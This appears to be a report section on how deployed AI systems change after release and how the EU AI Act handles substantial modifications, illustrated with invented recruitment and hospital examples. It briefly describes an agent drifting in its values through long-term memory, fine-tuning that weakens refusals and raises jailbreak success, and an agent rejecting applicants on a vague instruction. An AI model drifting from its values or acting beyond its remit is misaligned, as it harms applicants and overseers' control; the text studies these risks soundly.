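A stage-by-stage map works best when one stage ends before the next begins. After release the stages overlap, because recruiters use one version while engineers train another and the employer adjusts the settings. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer and the vendor then alter it in various ways. Similar changes to the recruitment tool could each undo an earlier choice:

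| Change | Earlier choice it alters | Why it may pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the last twelve months of applications | Which data to learn from, and sometimes which outcome to predict | The software and the procedure stay the same |
| Replacing the base model | The behaviour that fine-tuning and release tests had established | Recruiters see the same screen |
| New scoring weights or a lower cut-off | How to weigh wasted interviews against missed people | The vendor's settings page allows it |
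| Analysing applicants' videos | What counts as evidence about a person | It arrives as an extra feature |
| Ranking applicants for every job | What a good applicant is | Nothing in the software changes |
| Letting the system use other software by itself | Which decisions stay with people | Each new ability looks like a convenience |
| Giving it long-term memory | Behaviour that the provider tested before release | Nobody retrains anything |

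Retraining can change what a tool predicts, even though it looks the most harmless of these. The recruitment tool predicts who will stay at least three years, which nobody who applied in the last twelve months can have done yet. To train the tool on those applications, the provider needs another outcome, such as whether recruiters invited the applicant to an interview. The tool would then learn to copy recruiters, many of whom were already following its rankings. A data engineer could make this substitution just to keep a training script running, without knowing that a panel had spent its first meeting on the choice of outcome.

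Memory can change a system without any training. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, imagines a research agent that needs long-term memory to learn new topics over several months. Its memories alter its behaviour, sometimes because it has revised its values after thinking about moral philosophy, and the developers patch each problem they notice. The scenario is hypothetical, but a simpler system could have a similar problem if the provider tests it with an empty memory and recruiters use it after it has accumulated memories.

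### Update opacity

Suppose a recruiter has learned that the tool underrates people who have changed careers, and reads their applications whatever the score. After an update, the tool rates career changers fairly but underrates part-time workers. The recruiter still reads every career changer's application but doesn't know to do the same for part-time workers.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term *update opacity* for cases where a new version of a model gives a different output for the same input and even expert users can't say why. Most explanation tools help little because they cover only the current version. Hatherley cites research by Bansal and others in which people working with a model did much worse after an update, and recovered only as they relearned when to trust it. Copies of one model can also diverge. If two employers each retrain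 the same hiring tool on their own records, one copy may accept a CV that the other rejects.

Human experts change their minds too, and hospitals revise their guidelines. Hatherley replies that people can ask a colleague for reasons, and that one colleague affects far fewer decisions than a widely used model. This reply is persuasive for the recruiter but less so for rejected applicants, who could rarely question the recruiter either.

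Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, extend the idea to any change that alters a system's outputs or what they mean to users, such as a new threshold, screen layout or rule for human review. They describe update opacity as a failure of access to information, with three possible causes:

- *Nobody has the information in a usable form.* The provider didn't log the change, or kept no old version to compare.
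- *Somebody has it, but the user can't get it.* It may be in a technical document or another department, or arrive after the decision.
- *The user can get it but can't make use of it.* It may be too detailed, too abstract or too technical for someone with that job and that much time.

Each cause needs a different fix. The provider has to prevent the first before the update, because nobody can run an old model after the provider deletes it. An employer can often address the second by asking for the release notes and passing them on. Fixing the third requires a writer who knows what recruiters do.

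### Trustworthiness profiles

Telling users about every change would swamp them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for choosing which changes to report. Before release, the provider lists the properties that matter in that setting, such as accuracy, robustness or effective human oversight, and a way to measure each. This list is the system's *trustworthiness profile*:

$$P = \{(d_1, m_1), \dots, (d_n, m_n)\}$$

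Here $d_i$ is a property and $m_i$ is the method of measuring it. At time $t$, the measurements form a list of numbers, $m(t) = (m_1(t), \dots, m_n(t))$. A function $L$ sorts every possible list into one of a few levels, so the system's level at time $t$ is

$$T(t) = L(m(t))$$

In Ferrario and Hatherley's simplest example, accuracy is the only property, and the boundaries between three levels are at 0.68 and 0.9. A system whose accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.92 stays on the top level, while one that falls to 0.89 moves to the middle level. A drop in level calls for action, such as restoring the old version or reassessing the system. Ferrario and Hatherley prefer levels to a continuous scale because small fluctuations then don't keep triggering reviews. That is true in the middle of a level, but a system that hovers around 0.9 would still move back and forth between levels, so a provider would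 need some margin at the boundary.

An update can also matter to users without changing the level. For these cases, the provider compares the current measurements with those at deployment, time $t_0$, and discloses the update if the difference exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta(m(t_0), m(t)) > \varepsilon$$

It matters that each update is compared with the system as first deployed, not with the previous version. Suppose disclosure is required when the shortlisting ratio changes by more than 0.03, and each of five updates lowers it by 0.01. No update would require disclosure if compared only with the version before it, but by the fourth the ratio is 0.04 below its value at deployment.

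Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method determines which properties and thresholds are right, and ask for a documented justification of the choice. The profile is therefore another point where stakeholder values enter. If the provider fills it in alone, applicants will hear only about changes in the things the provider thought worth measuring.

### The recruitment tool after retraining

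Suppose the provider retrains version two of the recruitment tool, the one that passed its release test. It runs the old and new models on the same 400 past applications, 200 from each group, and knows which applicants turned out to be suitable. There are 50 suitable people in each group. The figures are invented:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 364 of 400 | 372 of 400 |
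| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Shortlisted from groups A and B | 50 and 42 | 50 and 38 |
| Shortlisting ratio | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Suitable people missed in groups A and B | 9 and 13 | 3 and 17 |

A monitor that tracks only accuracy shows an improvement of two percentage points. If the release rule requires accuracy of at least 0.9, the update passes easily, and the provider may well advertise the gain.

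A profile with both measures gives a different result. Let level 3 require accuracy of at least 0.9 and a ratio of at least 0.8. A system that meets only one of these conditions is on level 2, and one that meets neither is on level 1. Then

$$T(t_0) = L(0.91, 0.84) = 3, \qquad T(t_1) = L(0.93, 0.76) = 2$$

The new model is much better at recognising suitable people in group A and somewhat worse at recognising them in group B. Overall accuracy rises because the gains outnumber the losses. But the tool has dropped a level, so the provider should hold the update back.

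If the ratio had fallen only to 0.81, the tool would have stayed on level 3 and the disclosure rule would have applied. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest adding the absolute changes as a simple way to calculate $\Delta$, which gives 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. With a threshold of 0.04, the provider would have had to tell the employer. This sum treats gains and losses alike, so a version that raised the ratio by 0.05 and left accuracy unchanged would trigger the same notice. Ferrario and Hatherley allow providers to give losses more weight.

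Combining the measures into one score can hide changes that the separate measures would show. Suppose a dashboard weights accuracy at 0.8 and the ratio at 0.2. The old model scores 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.896. The new one scores 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.76, which is also 0.896, so the dashboard shows no change.

With only 200 applicants in each group, the fall could also be partly due to chance. But because both models scored the same applications, the provider can look at the people whose result changed. In group B, for example, 12 people might have dropped off the shortlist and eight joined it. If most of those 12 had career breaks, the provider would learn more from reading their applications than from the ratio.

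If recruiters came to trust the more accurate tool and stopped reading its explanations, applicants would lose individual attention, and even a profile with both measures would not show that loss.

### One update in a chain of hospital systems

Keeping a profile for each system is not enough when systems depend on one another. Schnurr gives an invented example of a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors:

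- *System A* estimates a patient's risk before surgery.
- *System B* advises on anaesthetic doses during the operation, and treats patients more cautiously if System A rates them as high-risk.
- *System C* watches for deterioration on the ward. It sounds the alarm sooner for high-risk patients and later for low-risk ones, so that nurses don't face constant false alarms.
- *System D* helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly using System C's estimate of whether a patient will get worse.

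The vendor of System A recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a plan the vendor declared in advance, so by itself it probably isn't a substantial modification under the EU AI Act. But "high risk" now describes a different set of patients, and the vendors of Systems B and C tested their products with the old ratings.

If an 80-year-old's rating falls from high to low, System B may now recommend a less cautious dose. On the ward, System C waits longer before raising an alarm. If System C also gives a lower estimate of deterioration, System D may suggest an earlier discharge. Each step might be right for this patient, since the new rating is probably more accurate. But three vendors can truthfully report that they changed nothing, and nobody has checked the steps in combination.

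The update has also changed a value choice. Somebody had decided how many false alarms nurses should tolerate to avoid missing a patient in trouble, but made that decision for the patients whom the old System A classified as low-risk. The GPT-4o update went wrong in a similar way, through changes that had each looked beneficial individually. The hospital is in the best position to prevent this because it alone sees all four systems. It could run the whole chain on past patients' records before accepting System A's update, if its contract lets it delay the update that long.

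### Later training and earlier alignment

Fine-tuning can weaken values that nobody meant to change. Companies that adapt a base model for medicine or law usually train it on harmless examples from the field, and often rely on safety tests of the original model. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. It found that harmless fine-tuning caused large changes in measured safety, and that models often improved on one test while getting worse on another, so it is unsafe to rely on tests of the original model.

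*SafeTune* (2026) compared 16 combinations of model and training data, again using harmless data. In 15 of them, the model refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. Training on mathematics lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. Training on computer code lowered one model's refusal rate by 64.5 points and another's by only 0.3, so a provider can't predict the damage from the subject of the training data.

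Safety results for medical models can depend heavily on the test. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that a general Llama model gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of high-risk medical queries. The figure was 61.2% for UltraMedical, a medical version of that model, but 4.8% for another medical version. Yet *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a consistent improvement in safety for UltraMedical. The studies tested different tasks, which may explain the contradiction, and a hospital that read only one of them would get the wrong impression of UltraMedical's safety.

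The rate at which a model refuses harmful requests is also a narrow measure of its values. *SafeTune* reports a case closer to recruitment, in which developers fine-tuned an assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its score for decision quality rose from 0.341 to 0.524, and it still refused 87.5% of generally harmful requests, down from 91.5%. But on prompts designed to make it break fair-lending rules, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that justified a decision by characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

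A general safety test would have missed most of this. However, the assistant was already unfit for fair lending before the fine-tuning, which made an existing problem worse rather than breaking a working safeguard. The percentages are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests a test with as few as 24 prompts. The attempted repair raised general refusals to 97.5%, above their original level, but 83.3% of the lending answers still showed bias.

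Several studies suggest that the damage is often reversible. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken refusals. Its measurements indicate that the model still recognises a harmful request internally, but that this recognition no longer controls the answer. This would explain why a few safety examples restore the refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. The models then did worse on tests of their values, and attempts to trick them into breaking their rules succeeded 20–60% of the time, up from about 2%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety samples brought the rate back to about 2% and reversed most of the decline on the values tests. This remedy is easy for a developer that has the original samples, but a company building on someone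 else's model may not have them.

Developers can also try to make values more durable. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an OpenAI model to show traits such as truthfulness and fairness, then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its medical answers got worse, but its scores on three broader tests of alignment fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for a model without the earlier training. They point out that the comparison model had not gone through reinforcement learning, so the benefit may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from rewarding those traits.

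That result fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that their alignment gains survived a further round of training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) is less encouraging. It tested training on values and principles between a model's general training and its fine-tuning. This extra training helped models behave well in new situations, but not reliably once the later training contained even small specification errors.

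Hardly any of this evidence concerns hiring, but it gives a provider good reason to repeat its fairness tests after any fine-tuning, even on data unrelated to fairness.

### When another company supplies the model

An employer that buys the tool may not know when the base model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes suppliers updating hosted models without changing the address customers use to reach them. Suppliers rarely disclose in their release notes what has become worse. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), researchers asked successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, 900 test questions, 50 times each, to separate real changes from random variation. In all nine comparisons, the newer model was reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others.

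Small updates may be safer than large ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge search results and found that a new generation could severely disrupt an existing system, while minor versions tended to be less disruptive. Returning to the older model after a successful upgrade can also lose more correct answers than the upgrade did.

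The most obvious disruption comes when a supplier withdraws a model. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications handled this. Among 180 genuine replacements, 14 involved a silent failure, in which the application hid the error instead of stopping. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A recruitment tool that failed in this way would give every applicant the same score, so its shortlisting ratio might look excellent despite the failure.

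The employer can still protect some earlier choices. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends keeping software on a particular model version where the supplier allows it, and repeating the tests after even a minor update. The employer could keep a few hundred old job applications for these tests, including the kinds of cases that applicants worried about. It also still controls its own settings, such as the cut-off. But a fixed version lasts only until the supplier retires it. A large employer may be able to negotiate a notice period and a right to test new versions, while a small one may have no better option than to switch suppliers or go back to reading applications itself.

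### New uses and absent stakeholders

Redeployment can make earlier choices unsuitable even if the software stays the same. In Schnurr's example, the retailer starts using its applicant-ranking tool to decide which existing staff to promote, and gives it their performance reviews and attendance records. The vendor never trained or tested the tool on such data.

If this happened with the recruitment tool, the people who helped set its requirements would have been thinking about outside applicants. An employee who sometimes misses work to care for a parent has a strong interest in how the tool treats attendance, but had no reason to join the original meetings. Predicting whether someone "stayed at least three years" also makes little sense for an employee who has been there for ten. An employee the tool passes over must keep working for the managers who used it, so complaining is riskier than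 it is for an applicant who can go elsewhere.

The old release test would still compare the same two groups and might produce a good ratio, but the comparison that now matters might be between carers and everyone else. Before redeploying a tool, a team could list the people it will affect and compare this with the list from the first consultation to find anyone who had no say in the requirements.

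Sometimes there is no first list. Schnurr also describes a company that licenses a general assistant for all its employees, including human resources staff who use it to summarise and compare CVs. If the supplier then lets the assistant plan and act by itself, it may contribute to hiring decisions although nobody deployed it for that purpose. Schnurr treats this as a problem of legal responsibility, but it is also a problem for consultation, because the company never meets to discuss whether to use AI in hiring and so has no occasion to consult applicants.

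### A changed system or changed values

When a tool no longer satisfies people, the system may have changed, the people it meets may have changed, or stakeholders may want something different. These causes need different responses. The provider can separate the first two by running both models on both years' applications. With invented figures, the shortlisting ratios might be:

| | Last year's applicants | This year's applicants |
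|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Retrained model | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Moving across a row changes the ratio by only 0.01, while moving down a column changes it by 0.07, so most of the fall comes from retraining. The provider should therefore repair the model rather than ask applicants whether they would accept 0.76, since they have given no sign of wanting a lower standard.

Suppose the ratio stays at 0.84, but the applicants' organisation has seen two years of results and no longer accepts 0.8 as the minimum. Or suppose applicants used to want the tool to ignore their online portfolios, but want it to consider them now that chatbots write so many cover letters. In both cases the tool still passes every test, because the tests check outdated requirements. Discovering this requires asking people again, since a trustworthiness profile covers only the properties the provider chose before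 release.

The provider should put the same questions to some of the original participants and to some new ones. If only the newcomers answer differently, the cause may be the change in participants rather than a change in anyone's views. The reasons for a change in views also matter. People who have learned how the tool works may have good grounds for a new demand, but the provider should not stop giving explanations merely because applicants have stopped expecting them.

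### Disclosure thresholds

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate their disclosure rule with an imagined tool that recommends whether to treat stroke patients on site, transfer them to a specialist centre or observe them further. After doctors have used it for eight months, new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images. The provider retrains the tool on recent cases, and its overall performance improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Under the rule, doctors would see a short on-screen notice giving the date of the update and the group affected, and could open a summary with one click. Auditors would get a full record.

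This suits people who have only minutes to decide, and it could fill a gap in responsibility. In Ferrario and Hatherley's scenario, a doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps a patient under observation who should have gone to the specialist centre, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the tool stayed within its permitted limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it introduced the tool, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

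Ferrario and Hatherley seem too optimistic in thinking that once users have acknowledged a notice, their later decisions rest on appropriate reliance. A click during a night shift shows that the notice appeared, but the doctor may not have understood it, and the hospital might use the click to blame the doctor. Disclosure also leaves the decision to update with the provider. A recruiter who reads a notice can at least compensate for the change, but applicants will never see the notice.

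### Compatible updates

A provider could instead try to avoid surprising people. Hatherley discusses a compatibility score, devised by Bansal and others, which measures how many of the old version's correct answers survive:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

Suppose the retrained recruitment tool is still right about 350 of the 364 applicants whom the old one judged correctly. Its compatibility score is 350/364, or about 0.96. But if 12 of the 14 new mistakes are about people in group B, the score is 0.99 for group A (180 of 182) and 0.93 for group B (170 of 182). Compatibility should therefore be reported by group, as accuracy is.

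A high score preserves what users have learned about when to trust a system, but insisting on compatibility tends to limit how much an update can improve performance. The score also doesn't measure whether an update fixes the old version's mistakes, so a new model could repeat all of them and still score 1. To calculate the score, the provider must know the right answers. Hatherley gives the example of sepsis, which has no universally agreed definition or diagnostic test. An employer has a similar difficulty with the applicants it rejected, because it never saw them do the job.

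### Councils that oversee updates

The Malawi project would go further than either of these remedies by giving community councils authority over updates to its crisis-reporting system. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* traces the idea to the economist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities can successfully manage shared resources such as fisheries and forests. Under this approach, the community keeps control of its data rather than handing it to trustees. A related project in the Philippines aims to let Indigenous communities decide how others digitise and use their traditional knowledge.

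The essay acknowledges three difficulties. Gender, age and ethnicity affect who speaks on a council and who gets heard. Funding may run out after a couple of years. Somebody also has to distinguish updates that are urgent from those that only seem urgent to the engineers.

A disclosure threshold could reduce the council's workload. The council would vote only on updates that changed the profile by more than a certain amount, which it could set itself. Engineers could install an urgent repair at once, but it would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This would work only if the old version remained available. If another company supplies the model and withdraws it, a vote to keep it has no effect, so the council also needs a say in choosing the supplier.

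Job applicants are harder to organise than villagers. They don't know one another, and most lose interest in the tool once they find work. The nearest equivalent might be a standing panel of representatives from trade unions and job seekers' organisations, with some recent applicants. It would need a budget for someone to explain each update, preferably with examples, because most people would find it easier to discuss 12 applications that had dropped off a shortlist than a ratio that had fallen from 0.84 to 0.76.

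## Rules for when a change must be reassessed

An applicants' panel that wants a say in updates mostly depends on the provider's goodwill, but some rules require someone to reassess a system after it changes. The most developed is in the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI across all sectors.

The Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, which include software for recruitment and promotion. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to check that it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. If somebody later makes a *substantial modification*, the law treats the result as a new system, which needs a new assessment.

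### The test for a substantial modification

The definition, which Schnurr analyses in detail, comes down to four questions:

1. *Is the system high-risk, and already on the market or in use?* If not, this test doesn't apply, although giving a system a new purpose can make it high-risk.
2. *Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment?* If so, the change is not a substantial modification.
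3. *Does the change affect compliance with the requirements?* Retraining might alter accuracy for different groups of applicants, for example.
4. *Does it alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed?*

For a high-risk system in use, let $P$ mean that the provider planned the change, $C$ that it affects compliance and $I$ that it alters the intended purpose. A change is a substantial modification, $S$, when

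$$S = \neg P \land (C \lor I)$$

A change must be reassessed only if the provider did not plan it and it affects either the system's compliance or its purpose.

The meaning of "affect" is less clear. Under the definition, a change counts if compliance "is affected", but Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, refers to any change that "may affect" it. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but doesn't override its articles, so a provider that tests an update and finds no effect can probably rely on the definition. Neither wording requires the change to make the system worse. Schnurr would include changes that make a system meet the requirements "to a different degree". Under the Blue Guide, the EU's general guidance on product rules, the test is instead whether a change creates a new hazard or increases the risk, which would leave out many improvements.

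Under the Blue Guide, when a change requires a new assessment, the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects the change doesn't affect.

For recruitment tools, Article 43 in the European Commission's edition has the provider carry out the assessment without an outside body. The provider therefore usually decides whether its own change is substantial and, if it is, also judges the result. Public authorities can disagree, but only if they find out about the change.

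### How the first assessment limits later ones

Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after release, or to its performance, don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and put them in the technical documentation. The preamble adds that the provider must have assessed them at the time. It also describes this kind of learning as automatic, which doesn't obviously cover engineers retraining a model once a year. But the general definition of a substantial change excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned, so planned retraining can qualify too.

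Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how much to cover in the first assessment. Suppose the provider of the recruitment tool could have written either of these plans:

| | Narrow plan | Broad plan |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Entry-level office jobs | Any job |
| Retraining | Once a year, on the same kinds of records, to predict the same outcome | Whenever necessary, on any employment records |
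| Minimum accuracy | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Minimum shortlisting ratio | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The retrained model in the earlier example had an accuracy of 0.93 and a shortlisting ratio of 0.76. Under the narrow plan, the ratio is too low, so the provider has to ask whether the change affects compliance. Under the broad plan, the same model is within the limits, so the provider can release it without a new assessment, even though the results for applicants in group B are the same.

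A provider has to assess the changes it plans, so it can't avoid review by planning for everything. The broad plan takes more work before release because it needs evidence that the tool would meet the Act's requirements for every kind of job and at a shortlisting ratio as low as 0.70. A narrow plan takes less work at first but leaves more reassessment for later, some of it to employers who want to adapt the tool. However, the Act sets no minimum shortlisting ratio, and the provider judges its own evidence, so a broad plan with weak evidence could stay in place for a long time.

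The plan is therefore an important entry point for stakeholder values. Applicants' representatives could help decide how far the ratio may fall, or which outcomes the tool may predict, before the provider has to consult them again. Article 43 does not require the provider to involve them. Even a sensible plan does not rule out update opacity, since a change within the assessed limits can still surprise users.

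### The retailer's recruitment tool

In Schnurr's example, a retailer buys a tool that the vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then starts using it for promotions and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes probably amount to a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. The variants are harder, and Schnurr leaves them open. The answers to them here are interpretations of the definition of substantial modification, which no court has yet applied to a recruitment tool.

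| Change | What decides the case | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion decisions with staff records | Whether the assessed purpose has changed | Substantial |
| Video analysis | Whether the vendor assessed this function and kind of data | Substantial unless planned |
| Ranking applicants for all jobs | Whether "entry-level shop jobs" is part of the purpose | Probably substantial |
| Routine retraining | Whether the results stay within planned limits | Routine if they do |
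| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off | Whether the vendor assessed those settings | Unclear |
| A new base model | Whether the plan covers replacement, and which tests the new model must pass | Substantial if unplanned and accuracy changes much |

Promotion is the clearest case because the Act lists it as a use distinct from recruitment. Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system, so the retailer must now carry out the conformity assessment and meet a provider's other legal duties.

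Since July 2026, Article 25 has required the original vendor to hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain known limitations and failures, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. But Schnurr finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the vendor about the modification. A retailer that doesn't realise it has become a provider is unlikely to ask for the documents.

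Reassessment can't make every version of the video feature legal. The European Commission lists emotion recognition in the workplace among the Act's prohibited practices, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, so a version that infers emotions may be banned.

Extending the tool to all jobs is more ambiguous, because the retailer is still using the same software to recruit. Schnurr wants guidance on how large an expansion within one listed use must be to count. But the definition refers to the purpose "for which the AI system has been assessed", and the vendor assessed this tool against a competency profile for shop work. That assessment doesn't show that the tool can identify good accountants. A vendor that had assessed the tool for "retail recruitment" could argue that the purpose hadn't changed.

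Whether retraining counts as routine depends on how precisely the plan describes it. The plan for the recruitment tool should name the outcome the tool predicts. Otherwise, a data engineer could replace "stayed at least three years" with "invited to an interview" and call the change retraining on fresh data of the same kind.

The retailer changes the scoring weights and cut-off through a settings page that the vendor supplied, so the vendor must have expected changes, but that doesn't mean it assessed the tool at every setting. The vendor could avoid the problem by locking the settings to a tested range, and the retailer would then know that going outside that range needs a new assessment.

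The learning exemption is little help when a vendor replaces the base model, because the change doesn't come from the old model learning. The vendor would have to rely on having planned the replacement. It can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet, but it can specify which tests a new model must pass and what happens if the model fails.

None of the variants covers an employer that stops reading the explanations of scores and starts rejecting everyone below the cut-off. The Act requires human oversight, and Schnurr includes changes to oversight in a proposed list of things that may affect compliance. The employer's new routine might therefore need reassessment even though the software is the same, and the provider is least likely to hear about this kind of change.

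### General assistants and agents

A general-purpose assistant usually has no conformity assessment, so there is no assessed purpose to compare with a new one. Under Article 25, anyone who gives such a system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. In Schnurr's example, a company becomes a provider without changing the underlying model. It connects an assistant to its own software, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons.

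A company is harder to classify if its human resources staff use a general assistant to summarise and compare CVs but still rank the candidates themselves. Schnurr compares these staff with university teachers who have an assistant write sample solutions and then grade students' answers against them. In both cases, a person makes the decision but bases it partly on material that the assistant selected or wrote.

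Counting all such uses would make many ordinary companies providers of high-risk systems, while counting none would let a company avoid the rules by having a recruiter retype the assistant's ranking. A sensible boundary might depend on how much the assistant's contribution affects the result. A summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification can matter as much as a low score, so calling the task "preparation" doesn't determine whether the use counts. The Act lets providers classify some preparatory tools as not high-risk, but a public authority can overrule them.

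Agentic features, which let an assistant plan and use other software by itself, make it unclear who has chosen the purpose. An agent asked to "sort out the vacancies in the Leeds shop" might collect applications, reject some and invite other applicants to interview. Schnurr thinks Article 25 fits this case badly, because it is written for cases where somebody deliberately modified the purpose. Here, the supplier added the features, the company connected the assistant to its files, and an employee gave a vague instruction. Until the law is clearer, the company could at least deny the agent access to the applicant database unless someone has approved that use. The company could also use the approval step to ask whom the decision affects.

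### When the rules apply, and to which systems

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation did not change the test for substantial modification.

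The drafts that the Commission published in 2026 still don't include guidance on the test for substantial modification. A Commission notice, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists the topic among its planned guidelines, but the draft published in May covers only which systems are high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). In June, Schnurr was still proposing what the guidelines on modification should contain, including lists of changes that do and don't count. Regulators already publish worked examples of this kind for medical software.

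Many existing systems will be exempt until somebody changes them. Commentaries give different cut-off dates, largely because the law has changed. The European Commission's FAQ, in a version from before the amendments, gives 2 August 2026. For private operators, the amended Article 111(2) sets the cut-off at the date when the Act's chapter on high-risk systems begins to apply, which is 2 December 2027 for the recruitment tool. Some parts of the chapter apply earlier, which leaves a little room for argument, but the preamble to the amendments links the exemption to the date when the "relevant provisions" apply.

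A provider needs to have sold only one copy of a system by then for the exemption to apply. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that further copies of the same type and model are also exempt as long as their design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them, and the Act's bans apply to both old and new systems.

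The exemption ends when the system undergoes "significant changes" in its design. According to Recital 177, this means much the same as a substantial modification, but two difficulties remain:

- *Purpose.* The recital mentions changes in "design or intended purpose", while Article 111(2) mentions only design. An employer that moves an old tool from recruitment to promotion without altering it might therefore argue that the exemption continues.
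- *Planned changes.* A tool sold before the rules applied may never have had a conformity assessment, so there may be no plan to show which changes its provider foresaw.

The exemption could also discourage repairs. Suppose a provider learns in 2028 that its exempt tool marks down applicants who have taken career breaks. If correcting the model counts as a significant change, the provider has to bring the whole tool into compliance, whereas leaving the fault alone creates no new duties under the Act. Discrimination law still applies, and few providers can keep a tool unchanged forever, because the supplier of its base model will eventually withdraw that model. But that could take several years, and the tool could process many thousands of applications in the meantime.

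### Who starts a review, and whom they ask

Reassessment under Article 43 checks compliance, so a provider could repeat every test and update every document without asking applicants whether they still accept the definition of a good hire.

Article 27 of the Act deals more directly with the people affected. It requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must list the groups it is likely to affect, the possible harms and the arrangements for complaints, and update this information if they consider that any of it has changed. A public hospital that extended a recruitment tool to promotions would have to add its own staff to the affected groups. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance, so an ordinary retailer is exempt. Recital 96 in the preamble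 suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, but does not require it.

According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and must inform people when such a system plays a part in decisions about them. This notice tells an applicant that the tool exists but gives them no say in how it works.

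EU data protection law goes a little further. If a company's use of personal data is likely to create a high risk, the company must assess that risk beforehand and seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". It must review the assessment when the risk changes. The law doesn't explicitly require the company to ask people again at that point, though that would be an obvious time to do it.

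The AI Act does require people's informed consent in one situation, when a provider uses the regulated route for testing a high-risk system in real conditions. Schnurr explains that this route also requires a plan and supervision by an authority. A provider may want to try an update on some real applicants before releasing it, but it is uncertain when doing so inside an existing service counts as such a test. If it does, the provider would need consent from a hundred applicants in a trial but not from the thousands who encountered the update after release.

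In the United States, the FDA uses *predetermined change control plans* for medical devices that contain AI. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the two main parts of such a plan as the changes the manufacturer expects to make and the methods it will use to keep the device safe and effective while making them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application, but must return to the FDA for significant changes outside the plan.

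This resembles the EU's exemption, except that a regulator examines the plan before anyone relies on it. The provider of a European recruitment tool approves its own plan. An outside reviewer would be more likely than the provider to question the broad plan's minimum ratio of 0.70. But the FDA reviews safety and effectiveness, and a manufacturer that stays within its plan has no duty to ask patients whether they accept the result.

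The US Department of Defense's 2020 instruction on software acquisition requires a "value assessment" at least once a year, so the review doesn't depend on anyone admitting that a change was important. The software's sponsor and users judge whether its benefits have been worth the investment. However, "value" here means usefulness to the mission, and the users are military staff. An equivalent review of the recruitment tool would have recruiters judge whether it saved them time and would leave out the applicants.

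HUDERIA, a method for assessing the impact of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, comes closest to having teams consult affected people again. A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in 2024. A team that uses it analyses the system's context, engages with stakeholders, assesses the likely harms and plans how to reduce them. The team is supposed to return to this work during the system's life, including when the system or its surroundings change, so the review includes stakeholder engagement. However, HUDERIA is voluntary and its users decide how much engagement is appropriate, so an employer could adopt it and hold only one short meeting.

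| Rule | What starts a review | Who decides that it is due | Whether affected people are asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, conformity assessment | An unplanned change to compliance or purpose | The provider, or whoever made the change | Not required |
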